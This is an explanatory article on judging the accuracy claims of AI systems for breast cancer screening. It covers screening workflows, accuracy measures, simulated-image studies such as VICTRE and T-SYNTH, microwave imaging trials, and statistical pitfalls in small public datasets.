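# AI-assisted breast cancer detection: how to judge whether test results will hold in clinical use

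## How breast screening works and where AI enters it

Breast cancer screening is the regular examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while treatment is more likely to succeed. The usual test is mammography, which is X-ray imaging of the breasts, repeated every one to three years. England offers it every three years to women from 50 up to their 71st birthday, and Germany's national programme covers women from 50 to 69. Very few of the women who attend have cancer, so radiologists and other trained readers spend most of their time examining images of normal breasts, and many programmes are short of readers. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that look for cancer in mammograms could ease that shortage and find cancers that people miss. Developers often report high accuracy for these systems. Whether a system is as accurate in a clinic depends on the data used to test it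 and on how the clinic uses it.

### From the X-ray to the result

Screening begins with four X-ray images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal view is taken from above, and the mediolateral oblique view is taken at an angle from the side. The two views help a reader tell a real lump from normal tissue that overlaps in one view.

In digital mammography, each view is a single flat picture. Digital breast tomosynthesis instead produces a stack of thin slices, which reduces the overlap of tissue. The X-ray tube swings through an arc, making a series of low-dose exposures, and a computer builds the slices from them. *MQSA National Statistics*, published by the US medical device regulator, the FDA, listed tomosynthesis at 8,266 of 8,963 certified mammography facilities in March 2025. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July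 2026, suggest tomosynthesis over digital mammography, but rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. AI research leans towards flat images, which were the only kind used in ten of the 13 studies pooled in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026).

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads the images. Most other organised programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and the second may or may not see the first one's opinion, depending on local practice. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, a British audit guide, estimates that adding a second reader increases the number of cancers detected by about 10%. It says double reading also increases the number of recalls (women called back for further tests) unless the readers settle their disagreements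 by consensus or arbitration.

Arbitration is the further human decision on whether to recall. The British *Arbitration guidance* says this can be made by a third reader alone or by a small panel. Some services arbitrate only when the two readers disagree, while others review every proposed recall, even when both readers agreed. This choice has a large effect on workload. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system on past scans from five UK services. The three services that arbitrated only disagreements did so for between 2.7% and 3.9% of examinations. The two that reviewed all proposed recalls arbitrated 5.6% and 12.1%.

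A recalled woman goes to an assessment clinic. England's *Breast screening pathway requirements* (2025) specify a "triple assessment" there: a clinical examination, more imaging and, where necessary, a needle test to remove a tissue sample. Women whose mammograms raise no concern should have their results within two weeks.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through the German programme, somewhat more than half of them with AI support. Out of every 1,000 women, about 118 had their images reviewed at a consensus conference (the German form of arbitration), 42 were recalled for further tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer. So about 36 of the 42 recalled women did not have the disease. First screens lead to far more recalls than later ones because the reader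 has no earlier images for comparison. In the part of the study without AI, the modelled recall rates were about 97 per 1,000 for first screens and 26 per 1,000 for later ones.

Recall rates also differ between countries. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) gives a rate of 10–12% per round for the United States, while European programmes generally aim for about 3–7%. An AI system that flags 8% of women would therefore have a low rate by American standards but a worryingly high one by Swedish standards.

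An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening appointment. According to the English guidance, *Breast screening* (2024), screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women, and about 3 more develop an interval cancer. On review, about 80% of the women with interval cancers had no cancer visible on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% had signs so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and only 7% had a cancer that most readers would have caught. Better reading, by people or by software, can therefore find only some of these cancers earlier.

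### What an AI system takes in and gives out

The system in the study by Kelly and colleagues is fairly typical. It takes the four standard images and returns a decision for the woman as a whole and for each breast, together with the regions it finds suspicious. It cannot handle every examination, and the study excluded women with breast implants, sets with missing or additional views, and images below a minimum size. A service that uses such a system needs human readers for those examinations. Performance can also depend on the type of image. *ESR Essentials*, the recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), describes a system built for digital mammography that lost sensitivity on synthetic mammograms, the flat images that a computer derives from tomosynthesis. It advises against that use without proper tuning.

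The software gives each examination a score, on a scale of 1 to 10 in some products and 0 to 100 in others, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion. It flags examinations that score at or above a decision threshold, which somebody has to set. Small changes to the threshold can noticeably change the results. Sossavi and colleagues report a Danish simulation, by Elhakim and colleagues, in which AI replaced one of two readers. With a threshold of 9.57 out of 10, the combination of AI and human recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000. Raising the threshold to 9.71, with the same software and the same women, lowered these figures to 2.71% and 5.13. A claim that a system detects some share of cancers is therefore incomplete without the threshold used.

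### Four ways of using it

In its most modest use, the software marks images for a human reader. It outlines suspicious areas, often with a score beside each, and the reader decides. The marks may be visible from the start or appear only after the reader has formed an opinion. The German system used the second approach. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspect region outlined, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. Schiaffino and colleagues give two cases that illustrate how much marks can change readers' decisions. Four of 14 radiologists recalled a woman with invasive cancer without AI support, and 11 did so with it. For a woman without cancer, the number who recalled her fell from 12 to 7. The gains were small across the whole of what appears to be the same kind of reading test, with sensitivity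 rising from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%.

In a double-reading programme, AI can also replace the second reader. One person and the software each read the mammogram, and people arbitrate any disagreements. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) describes a more cautious version, which accepts the AI as second reader only when it agrees with the first human and otherwise sends the examination to a second human. When Kelly and colleagues simulated the replacement on past scans, human reads before arbitration fell by 46%, but arbitration reads rose by 60%, so total reader time fell by only about 32%. Some services let radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) do the reads before arbitration but not the arbitration itself, so the remaining work may fall on the staff in shortest supply.

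A third use of AI is to sort examinations into those that need one reader and those that need two. The software scores each examination first. In MASAI, a large Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the higher-scoring examinations.

In the last use, the software clears the examinations it scores lowest, and no person reads them. This is attractive because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) points out. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports a Spanish trial in which radiologists read only about a third of examinations, with roughly 15% more cancers found and nearly 15% more recalls. In the German study,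 the software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, radiologists read them anyway, and 45 of these women turned out to have cancer. By this estimate, a programme without human readers for that group would have missed those 45 at that screen, out of 2,881 cancers in all. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this arrangement but did not try it on patients.

Official bodies do not yet agree on which uses of AI are acceptable. The European Commission suggests double reading with AI support rather than without it, and suggests not replacing two readers with one who uses AI. New Italian guidelines go further and suggest using AI to choose which examinations need one reader and which need two, but they advise against replacing the second reader with software, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence revolutionises mammography screening*. Both sets of recommendations are tentative, and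 the Commission rates the certainty of its evidence on AI as very low.

The intended use also determines which errors matter most. If the AI only marks images, the one or two people reading them may still find a cancer it overlooks, but if it clears examinations alone, that cancer is missed. An accuracy figure measured in one arrangement should therefore not be used as evidence of accuracy in another.

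### The basic measures

Each screened woman falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a woman with cancer whom the test flags, and a false negative (FN) is a woman with cancer whom it does not flag. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a woman without cancer whom the test flags, and a true negative (TN) is a woman without cancer whom it does not flag. Most of the usual measures of test performance are ratios of the counts in these groups.

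If 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer, an AI system with 80% sensitivity finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, which is 497 women. Of the 545 women it flags, 48 have cancer, or about 9%. On a test set of 10,000 examinations, half of which show cancer, the same system flags 4,000 of the 5,000 cancers and 250 of the 5,000 normal examinations, so about 94% of its flags are correct.

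| Measure | Formula | Screening: 60 cancers in 10,000 | Test set: 5,000 cancers in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 48 ÷ 60 = 80% | 4,000 ÷ 5,000 = 80% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 9,443 ÷ 9,940 = 95% | 4,750 ÷ 5,000 = 95% |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 48 ÷ 545 = 8.8% | 4,000 ÷ 4,250 = 94.1% |
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) ÷ all women | 5.45% | 42.5% |
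| Cancer detection rate | 1,000 × TP ÷ all women | 4.8 per 1,000 | 400 per 1,000 |

Nothing about the system has changed between the two columns. The positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of women who have cancer, as well as on the test:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

When cancer is rare, the second term in the denominator is larger than the first, meaning that false alarms outnumber the cancers found. For the same reason, a small change in specificity can have a large effect on the number of false alarms. If specificity in the example fell from 95% to 94%, false alarms would rise from 497 to 596, an increase of a fifth.

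Sossavi and colleagues calculate that at a typical European prevalence of 0.5%, 10,000 screening examinations contain only about 50 cancers. To make it affordable to study enough cancers, researchers use enriched datasets, which are test sets with a far higher share of cancers than a screening population has. But a positive predictive value from an enriched dataset is almost no guide to a clinic's results until it is recalculated at the clinic's own prevalence. The review excluded datasets with more than 10% cancers unless their results had been corrected for prevalence.

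The example may also overstate how well the system would perform in a clinic, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Either could fall if the test set has more obvious cancers or easier normal examinations than the clinic does. Schiaffino and colleagues cite an AI system for breast MRI whose AUC was 0.84 on a balanced dataset and 0.72 on data resembling a screening population.

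AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate women with cancer from women without it, across all possible thresholds. It has a simple reading:

AUC = probability that a random cancer case scores higher than a random cancer-free case (with ties counting as half)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which a commercial system reached 0.93. This means that if we randomly pick one woman with cancer and one without from that group, the woman with cancer will have the higher score about 93 times in 100. AUC involves no threshold, so a clinic cannot tell from it how many women the system will flag.

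A clinic can calculate its cancer detection rate without waiting years to learn whose cancer it missed. In US registry data, *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* (2014) found a median rate of 4.4 per 1,000 among individual physicians, with the middle 80% between 2.4 and 7.0. But rates are hard to compare between places because they rise with the amount of cancer in the population as well as with the reader's skill.

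Missed cancers show up later, in the interval cancer rate. England calculates it as follows, counting only invasive cancers (those that have spread into surrounding breast tissue):

Interval cancer rate = 1,000 × women with an invasive interval cancer within 36 months ÷ eligible women screened

Measured sensitivity also depends on how long a study follows women after screening. To decide which women had cancer, a study needs a reference standard, the evidence (such as biopsy and years of follow-up) that settles each case. Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screen, including interval cancers and those found at the next round. On that count, their AI system had a sensitivity of 54%, against 44% for the first human reader. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screen, the same system had a sensitivity of 91% on the same women. Both figures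 are correct, so a buyer who sees 91% from one company and 54% from another may be seeing a difference in length of follow-up rather than in how well the systems detect cancer.

A correct flag is less useful if it doesn't show where the cancer is. The system flagged 25% of the women who went on to have an interval cancer, but it marked the precise lesion in only 58% of those cases. A radiologist who looks at the wrong spot may well dismiss the warning.

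### The kinds of evidence

Claims about accuracy may rest on any of six kinds of evidence, which stand at very different distances from a working clinic:

- Simulated images come from a computer model of the breast, in which the researcher knows exactly where the tumour is.
- Laboratory models are physical stand-ins for the breast, with an artificial tumour inside, which a real scanner examines.
- Small collections are sets of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand past patient scans, often enriched with cancers.
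- Large past cohorts are tens of thousands of earlier screening examinations, on which the AI's answers meet the outcomes that women actually had.
- Silent running puts the AI to work on live examinations without letting its output affect care.
- Live trials let the AI influence decisions about women and compare the results with ordinary practice.

Mammography AI now has some prospective evidence, though most of its evidence is still retrospective. Sossavi and colleagues class only two of their 13 studies as prospective service evaluations or randomised trials. Microwave imaging, which sends weak radio waves through the breast and looks for differences in how tissues scatter them, is still moving from simulation to testing in patients.

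Anyone deciding whether to trust a system needs to know how well results from one kind of test predict results from the next. Kelly and colleagues tested a system on a large past cohort and then in silent running, and the result carried over only in part. The system separated cancers from normal breasts equally well on old and new examinations, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts both times. But at the threshold the team had chosen on the older examinations, it flagged more than 11% of women at each of two London services, over twice the first human reader's rate, and the team had to change the threshold after about two weeks.

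## Judging results from simulated images and laboratory models

Developers usually try a new breast imaging method on a computer model before they try it on women. They report the results as sensitivity or AUC, the same measures they would use for patients, so readers can easily mistake simulated results for clinical ones. A simulation can show that a method works in principle, or that it performs poorly on a certain type of breast. To judge how far the result applies in a clinic, readers need to know how the researchers made the images and whether anyone has compared the result with data from real patients.

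### Two ways to make an artificial mammogram

One way to make an artificial mammogram is to calculate it from physics. Researchers build a three-dimensional digital breast, place a digital tumour in it, and compute how X-rays would pass through both and strike a detector. The other way is to use a generative model, a neural network that learns from real scans what mammograms look like and then produces new ones. *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2023) notes that generative models can be faster. But they need large collections of real images to learn from, and researchers often want artificial images because real ones are scarce.

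A physics simulation contains only what its makers put into it. If all its tumours have the same shape, software can score well without being tested on more difficult ones. The images may also differ from clinical ones in sharpness and contrast, because manufacturers keep their image-processing methods secret and researchers have to approximate them. In *T-SYNTH*, Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues (2025) blame this for much of the difference between their simulated images and real ones.

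An image made by a generative model may look realistic and still be wrong. Wiedeman and colleagues give several reasons. The model cannot learn details that the original scanner did not capture. It repeats the mistakes of the people who marked the tumours, and it can also repeat the biases of the original collection. Those biases are a particular problem because researchers most want artificial images of the patients who are underrepresented in real collections. Wiedeman and colleagues cite work by Kelkar and colleagues, in which generative adversarial networks (an earlier kind of generative model) failed to reproduce several clinically relevant features of their training images. Errors can also build up when models learn from the output of other models.

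The right answer is also harder to establish for a generated image than for a physics simulation, where researchers place the tumour in a digital breast themselves. If a generative model draws a "tumour" on request, the only evidence that the result resembles cancer is the image itself.

### The VICTRE study, step by step

FDA researchers published VICTRE (Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation), a trial simulated entirely by computer. *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the simulation would have led the regulator to the same decision as a human trial. The FDA already had a human trial, which supported an application for a Siemens tomosynthesis system. That trial involved about 400 women according to the paper's introduction, but 326 according to its methods section.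 Each woman had both tomosynthesis and full-field digital mammography, and 31 radiologists took part. VICTRE tested an imaging machine rather than an AI product, but it allows a direct comparison of simulated and human evidence on the same question.

The software first generated each breast at random within a fixed outline, with skin, fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments. The team made 2,986 of these synthetic patients in four density categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. Glandular tissue looks white on a mammogram, as tumours do, so dense breasts are harder to read. A mechanical model then flattened each breast to a thickness of 3.5 to 6 cm, as the plates of a mammography machine would.

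Next, the team placed lesions in 1,944 of the breasts, at sites where cancers commonly start. Each lesion was either a spiculated mass (a lump with spikes) 5 mm across or a cluster of five calcifications (specks of calcium), each less than 0.2 mm wide. To save computing time, the team placed up to eight lesions in one breast and cut them out as separate cases.

A program then traced huge numbers of simulated X-rays through each breast, using known physics and random numbers. It produced a flat mammogram and 25 tomosynthesis exposures, with settings copied from the Siemens machine. Siemens does not publish its method for turning exposures into slices, so the team used a standard one instead.

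Finally, the team used 30 computational readers to assess the images. These were statistical detectors, much simpler than a modern neural network. The team gave each reader the lesion's shape and location in advance, so it only had to determine whether the lesion was present in a small region. A radiologist has to search both breasts and then judge whether anything suspicious is likely to be cancer.

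The AUCs in the two trials were as follows:

| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lesions, simulated | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 |
| All lesions, human trial | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
| Masses, simulated | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 |
| Masses, human trial | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcifications, simulated | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 |
| Calcifications, human trial | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

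Tomosynthesis performed better overall in both trials, and by similar amounts. Badano and colleagues conclude that a regulator relying on the simulation would have made a similar decision.

For calcifications, however, the two trials point in opposite directions. The human result is uncertain because it rests on only 29 calcified lesions, but the simulation could plausibly be wrong because its synthetic patients kept perfectly still. Real women move slightly during an examination, and a tomosynthesis scan takes many times longer than a flat mammogram, so movement could blur it more. The simulation may therefore have made tiny specks look sharper than they would in a clinic. The team's claim that tomosynthesis "undoubtedly outperforms" mammography for calcifications is too confident, because the human trial did not support it.

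The absolute figures deserve even less weight than the differences. During preparation, the team adjusted the lesions until the mammography result was comparable to published values, so the simulated AUC of 0.901 partly reflects that adjustment and is not a prediction. The difference between the two techniques is a fairer test because the team did not look at tomosynthesis results during this work. For the same reason, a simulation is generally more useful for comparing two systems than for estimating the accuracy of either.

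Even when a simulation correctly compares how well two methods detect cancer, it doesn't show whether patients benefit. CURE's *3D vs. Standard Mammograms* (2026) describes the results of TOSYMA, a German randomised trial of nearly 100,000 women. Tomosynthesis found a larger share of cancers at screening than standard mammography, in line with VICTRE. The rate of interval cancers was 24% lower with tomosynthesis, but this difference was not statistically significant. Researchers need to follow real women for years to establish whether there is a clinical benefit.

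### Testing and training AI on simulated breasts

The FDA group later used the VICTRE software to study AI. Sizikova and colleagues released M-SYNTH, a set of about 45,000 simulated mammograms from 1,200 digital breasts. They varied the density of the breast, the size and density of the mass, and the radiation dose, which ranged from 20% to 100% of the recommended level. They then trained a neural network by adjusting it to fit labelled images from the set, and tested it on other images.

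The network found larger and denser masses more easily, and in most cases it did worst in dense breasts. A radiologist would expect this, so it suggests that the simulation behaves sensibly but gives a buyer little new information. A more useful finding is that the network did best when the training and test breasts had the same density, and got worse as the difference in density grew. The effect of radiation dose is unclear, because the abstract reports a drop in performance at lower doses while the results section reports almost no effect.

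Sizikova and colleagues also trained the network on 410 real mammograms from a Portuguese collection and tested it on the simulated ones. It scored lower but showed similar trends, which is some evidence that the simulated images are realistic. The team did not run the opposite test, on real images, which is the one a clinic needs. They caution that simulated testing may not fully show how a system will perform in the real world.

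T-SYNTH does include tests on real images. Wiedeman and colleagues first simulated 9,000 images, half with a lesion, adding tomosynthesis to the flat mammograms and again varying breast density, lesion size and lesion density. A network trained and tested on these images again showed the expected pattern. The team then trained networks on real scans from EMBED, an American collection, with and without simulated images, and tested them on other EMBED patients. Adding simulated images improved the detection of marked findings, particularly in breasts with scattered glandular tissue and in dense breasts.

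The study is less clear about how many real images the simulated ones can replace. In the main text, the team reports a marked improvement after swapping 40% to 80% of the real training images for simulated ones, but in the appendix they conclude that replacing nearly 60% gave the same average performance as using real images alone. Results varied substantially between runs, which the team attributes to small test sets. The size of the real test set is also uncertain, since the text gives 800 examples and an appendix table lists 272 images. The study supports using simulated images to supplement a small collection of real ones, but it doesn't establish how accurate the resulting system would be in screening.

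The same team also used Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator, to draw lesions at chosen spots on real mammograms that had none. The baseline detector had trained on only 100 real images with lesions and 400 without. Adding 300 generated lesions to the training data improved its detection of findings in real patients. The unmodified generator helped less than T-SYNTH, but it helped more after the team adapted it using 16 real lesions.

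This result is encouraging for training, but a detector trained on few real examples is easy to improve. The result also doesn't support testing a system on generated images. A good test on real patients should reveal any damage from errors in the training images, but errors in the test images make the accuracy figure itself unreliable, and a buyer can't tell that from the figure.

Alfaro Vergara, Araya Caro and colleagues (*In Silico Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Dataset for the Comparative Analysis*, 2025) used the VICTRE software for a different task, outlining tumours in small regions of tomosynthesis slices. They simulated 30 breasts and 30 tumours, varying breast density, tumour size and tumour density, and cut the results into 230 images. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of the tumour that the network outlined with the share of its outline that was tumour.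 Scores on simulated images ranged from 46% to 85% across 13 networks, but no network differed significantly from the reference network in statistical tests. The test set was probably too small to separate them. The team also treated slices of the same tumour as independent images, so neighbouring slices may have appeared in both the training and test sets.

The team then added 20 real images and retrained one network, which scored 79%. That score appears to come from 25 test images that mixed simulated and real cases in the same proportions as the full set. If so, only about two were real. The team also ran the network on 20 more real images, but they show only examples of the output and give no score. The 79% is therefore almost no guide to performance in patients. They also call the VICTRE software "FDA-cleared", whereas the FDA researchers who developed it describe it as open-source.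 Even if the software were cleared, that would not mean the FDA had cleared an AI system trained on its images.

### Microwave imaging, from simulation to patients

The history of microwave imaging shows how much can change between a simulation and a screening trial. Cancer cells hold more water and sodium than healthy ones, so they scatter radio waves differently, and a computer uses the scattered signals to estimate where they are. The examination uses no X-rays and does not compress the breast.

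How hard a simulated tumour is to detect depends on the tissue around it. Rana, Dey and colleagues (2021), in *Radial Basis Function for Breast Lesion Detection from MammoWave Clinical Data*, cite an early figure of up to a fivefold difference in electrical properties between tumours and healthy tissue. Newer studies have confirmed such a large contrast only for fatty tissue. For glandular tissue, it may be as small as 1.1 to 1, according to Reimer and Pistorius (2023), in *Review and Analysis of Tumour Detection and Image Quality Analysis*. A simulated tumour surrounded by fat is therefore much easier to detect than a real one in a dense breast, where a new technique would be most useful.

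The most common methods of forming an image assume that the waves travel in straight lines at a single speed, and ignore that they weaken and scatter repeatedly. A simulation that makes the same assumptions will produce cleaner images than a real breast would, which can make test results look better than they would in clinical use.

Laboratory models remove some of the assumptions made in simulations because real antennas scan a physical object. Reimer and Pistorius reviewed 184 experimental papers and describe a recurring fault, a bright spot that looks like a tumour but appears in the wrong place or in a model with no tumour. Researchers must scan healthy breasts or tumour-free models to discover such false alarms, but only 52 of the 164 papers that relied on images included these scans.

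Eleven papers in the review reported sensitivity, which ranged from 63% to 100%. Only four gave specificity, which ranged from 20% to 65%. The lowest specificities came from laboratory models, even though patients are harder to image. However, most of the patient studies were not designed to measure specificity, and several included only women with known lesions. In some, the people reading the images may also have known that a lesion was present.

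Machine learning has produced better figures, many of them from MammoWave, an Italian device with two antennas that rotate around the breast. Rana and colleagues tested it on 61 breasts from 35 patients and reported 91% accuracy, 84% sensitivity and 97% specificity. However, these figures are for detecting any lesion, not just cancer. Of the 36 breasts with lesions, only 11 had a confirmed cancer, while 22 had benign lesions and three had no final diagnosis available.

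Another concern is that the 91% figure is probably too high, because the team chose its settings by looking at the results. Each scan yields about 1.9 million measurements, so with only 61 breasts, software can easily find patterns that fit by chance. Accuracy was about 80% when the team used the measurements directly. The team then condensed the data into between 40 and 80 components, varied the share of breasts used for training, and reported the best combination. Reimer and Pistorius found similar problems in all five MammoWave machine-learning studies they reviewed. Each had possible or explicit data leakage, where information from the test cases reaches the software during development, and none had a true test set.

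A larger study followed at several hospitals. The abstract of *MammoWave Breast Imaging Device* (2023), a conference paper, reports a sensitivity of 82% on 382 breasts but no specificity. The abstract of the journal article, *A multicentric, single arm, prospective, stratified clinical investigation to evaluate MammoWave's ability* (Ghavami, Ghavami and colleagues, 2023), reports a specificity of about 50%. This figure results from the team setting the thresholds at the median values from the first 15 women at each site, all of whom had healthy breasts. By definition, half of those values lie above the median, so about half of all healthy breasts would trigger a false alarm.

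The study again tested detection of any lesion, cancerous or benign. Of the 272 breasts with lesions, 90 had cancer and 182 had benign lesions, but sensitivity was about the same when the team counted only the cancers. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of them with cancer, a test with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 50% would find about 49 cancers and raise 4,970 false alarms. The number of false alarms could be higher because these figures are per breast, and most women have two breasts that could trigger one.

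MammoWave is now in a trial of 10,000 women who attend ordinary screening in five European countries. *Microwave imaging for breast cancer screening* (Álvarez Sánchez-Bayuela, Fernández Martín and colleagues, 2024) sets targets of more than 75% sensitivity and more than 90% specificity. The researchers count only biopsy-confirmed cancer as positive and plan to follow each woman for two years, so the trial will be much stronger evidence than the earlier studies. The AI was trained on data from an earlier multicentre study, and its developers reported up to about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity on that study.

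Even if the device meets its targets, it may not be suitable for screening on its own. At 90% specificity, it would flag about 10% of women without cancer, above the 3–7% recall rate that European programmes aim for. If the 90% applies to each breast separately, the share flagged could approach 20%. CORDIS's *Innovative and safe microwave-based imaging technology*, the project's report on the European Union's research website, mentions possible use in young women, women at high risk and women with dense breasts. The trial will include many women with dense breasts, but it excludes women under 45 and those with known high-risk mutations, so it will provide little direct evidence for young or high-risk women.

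Changes to the software could also complicate the result. The team plans to fine-tune the AI on data from the first 500 women and review its performance after 3,000 have enrolled. They will update it if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval falls below 60% for sensitivity or 70% for specificity. At the expected cancer rate, 3,000 women would have only about 28 cancers, so even a system with a true sensitivity of 75% could easily trigger an update. The most convincing figures would come from women scanned after the final change.

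The trial does not appear to have reported results by early December 2026. Decentrialz's *A Clinical Investigation to Evaluate Microwave Imaging Via MammoWave®*, a copy of the registry entry dated May 2026, still lists it as recruiting. Another copy, Tundra Space's *A Multicentric, Prospective Clinical Investigation to Evaluate Microwave Imaging Via MammoWave®*, gives a completion date of 15 December 2026. The protocol also schedules the first evaluation for December. Women who joined in 2026 will not complete two years of follow-up until 2028, so early results may overstate sensitivity.

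### What simulation can and cannot do

The main advantage of simulation is control. Researchers can simulate X-rays of the same digital breast at five different doses to see when an AI system starts to fail, which would be unethical to do with a real woman. They can also change the size of a tumour without changing anything else, or create thousands of examples of a rare condition. And they know exactly what each digital breast contains, whereas even biopsy and follow-up can leave some doubt about a real patient.

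Simulation can also save time and money. *In silico imaging clinical trials* (Badano, 2021) estimates that VICTRE needed about a third of the resources of the human trial and took 1.75 years instead of about four. Developers can even test a machine before it is built. This makes simulation a good way to reject weak designs early and to decide what a human trial should examine.

But what researchers choose to include in a simulation limits what they can learn from it. Badano acknowledges that VICTRE's breasts had no chest muscle and that its lesions lacked the variety of real ones. About 15% of the lesions in the human trial were architectural distortions (disturbances in the pattern of the tissue) or asymmetries, and VICTRE included neither. Its masses were all 5 mm across, while at least 100 of the 134 cancerous lesions in the human trial measured 10 mm or more. M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH contain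 masses but no calcifications. Simulation is better at measuring known problems than at revealing unexpected ones, because poor positioning, a failing detector or an unusual implant will affect the results only if somebody thinks to model it.

Lesions are also far more common in these datasets than in clinical practice. About two-thirds of VICTRE's synthetic patients had a lesion, as did half of the images in T-SYNTH, so a clinic cannot use them to estimate its positive predictive value or recall rate. Some researchers also simulate how readers and AI would share the work, but those results depend on further assumptions about how people behave.

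### Questions to ask of a simulated result

Someone assessing a system on this kind of evidence could put the following questions to its developer:

- How did you make the images? If they came from a generative model, whose scans did it learn from, and did any of those patients also appear in the test?
- What did the software have to do? Searching a whole breast is harder than judging a small region that may contain a lesion, or outlining a tumour that somebody has already found.
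- What counted as a correct detection? A system that finds cysts and other benign lesions may have high sensitivity and still be of little use for finding cancer.
- How many different breasts and tumours were there? Hundreds of images may come from only a few dozen tumours.
- How many breasts without a lesion did you test, and how many did the system flag? A sensitivity figure is not enough without this.
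- What did you adjust after seeing the results? The reported accuracy should come from cases that played no part in those choices.
- Which kinds of breast, lesion and equipment fault did you leave out, and how common are they among the women we screen?
- Have you tested the same version of the system on real patients? If so, ask for those results separately from the simulated ones, along with the number of women and cancers behind them. If not, the simulated accuracy is a reason to run such a test, and the clinic should not use it to predict how many cancers the system will find.

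## Checking results from small or public datasets

A system's first results on real patients usually come from a few hundred women at one hospital or from a public dataset. Public datasets let teams compare methods on the same images, and many papers on breast AI use nothing else. A high score on such data may mean that the system detects cancer well, but it may also come from luck, overlap between the test and training images, clues unrelated to cancer, or a choice of easy cases. The published paper often contains signs of these problems, so a buyer can look for them before asking for a new test.

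Some of the best measurements of these errors come from two public collections. BUSI holds 780 breast ultrasound images of 600 women from a hospital in Cairo. BreakHis holds 7,909 microscope images of breast tumour tissue from 82 patients. Neither concerns screening, but the same errors can occur with mammograms.

### Count the women with cancer

A sensitivity of 95% could mean that a system found 19 of 20 cancers or 190 of 200. The percentage is the same, but the uncertainty is very different:

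| Cancers found | Sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 75.1% to 99.9% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.2% to 100% |
| 190 of 200 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.6% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution. For 19 of 20, the lower limit is the true sensitivity at which a system would find 19 or more cancers only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the sensitivity at which it would find 19 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So a system that finds 19 of 20 may miss a quarter of all cancers, or almost none. Adding thousands of normal examinations to the test doesn't narrow this range, because sensitivity is calculated only from the women who have cancer.

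The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and several images of one woman are not. They show the same tumour in the same breast, so if the software misses it in one image, it will probably miss it in the others. Suppose a test set has ten images from each of 20 women with cancer, and the system fails on every image of one woman. It has then found cancer in 190 of 200 images, but in only 19 of 20 women, and the wider interval is the right one. When errors are only partly shared, a standard approximation is:

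Effective number of images = images ÷ [1 + (images per woman − 1) × correlation]

The correlation is 0 if errors on a woman's images are unrelated, and 1 if the system always gets all of her images right or all of them wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, the 200 images in the example provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

Public datasets are often much smaller than their image counts suggest:

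| Collection | Patients | Images | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIAS | 161 | 322 | Film mammograms |
| INbreast | 115 | about 400 | Digital mammograms |
| CBIS-DDSM | 1,566 | 10,239, including close-ups | Scanned film mammograms |
| CMMD | 1,775 | about 3,700 | Digital mammograms |
| BUSI | 600 | 780 | Ultrasound |
| BreakHis | 82 | 7,909 | Microscope images |

Even specialists mix up images and cases. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging* (You, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the MIAS dataset as 322 images of 161 patients, but *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 322 cases.

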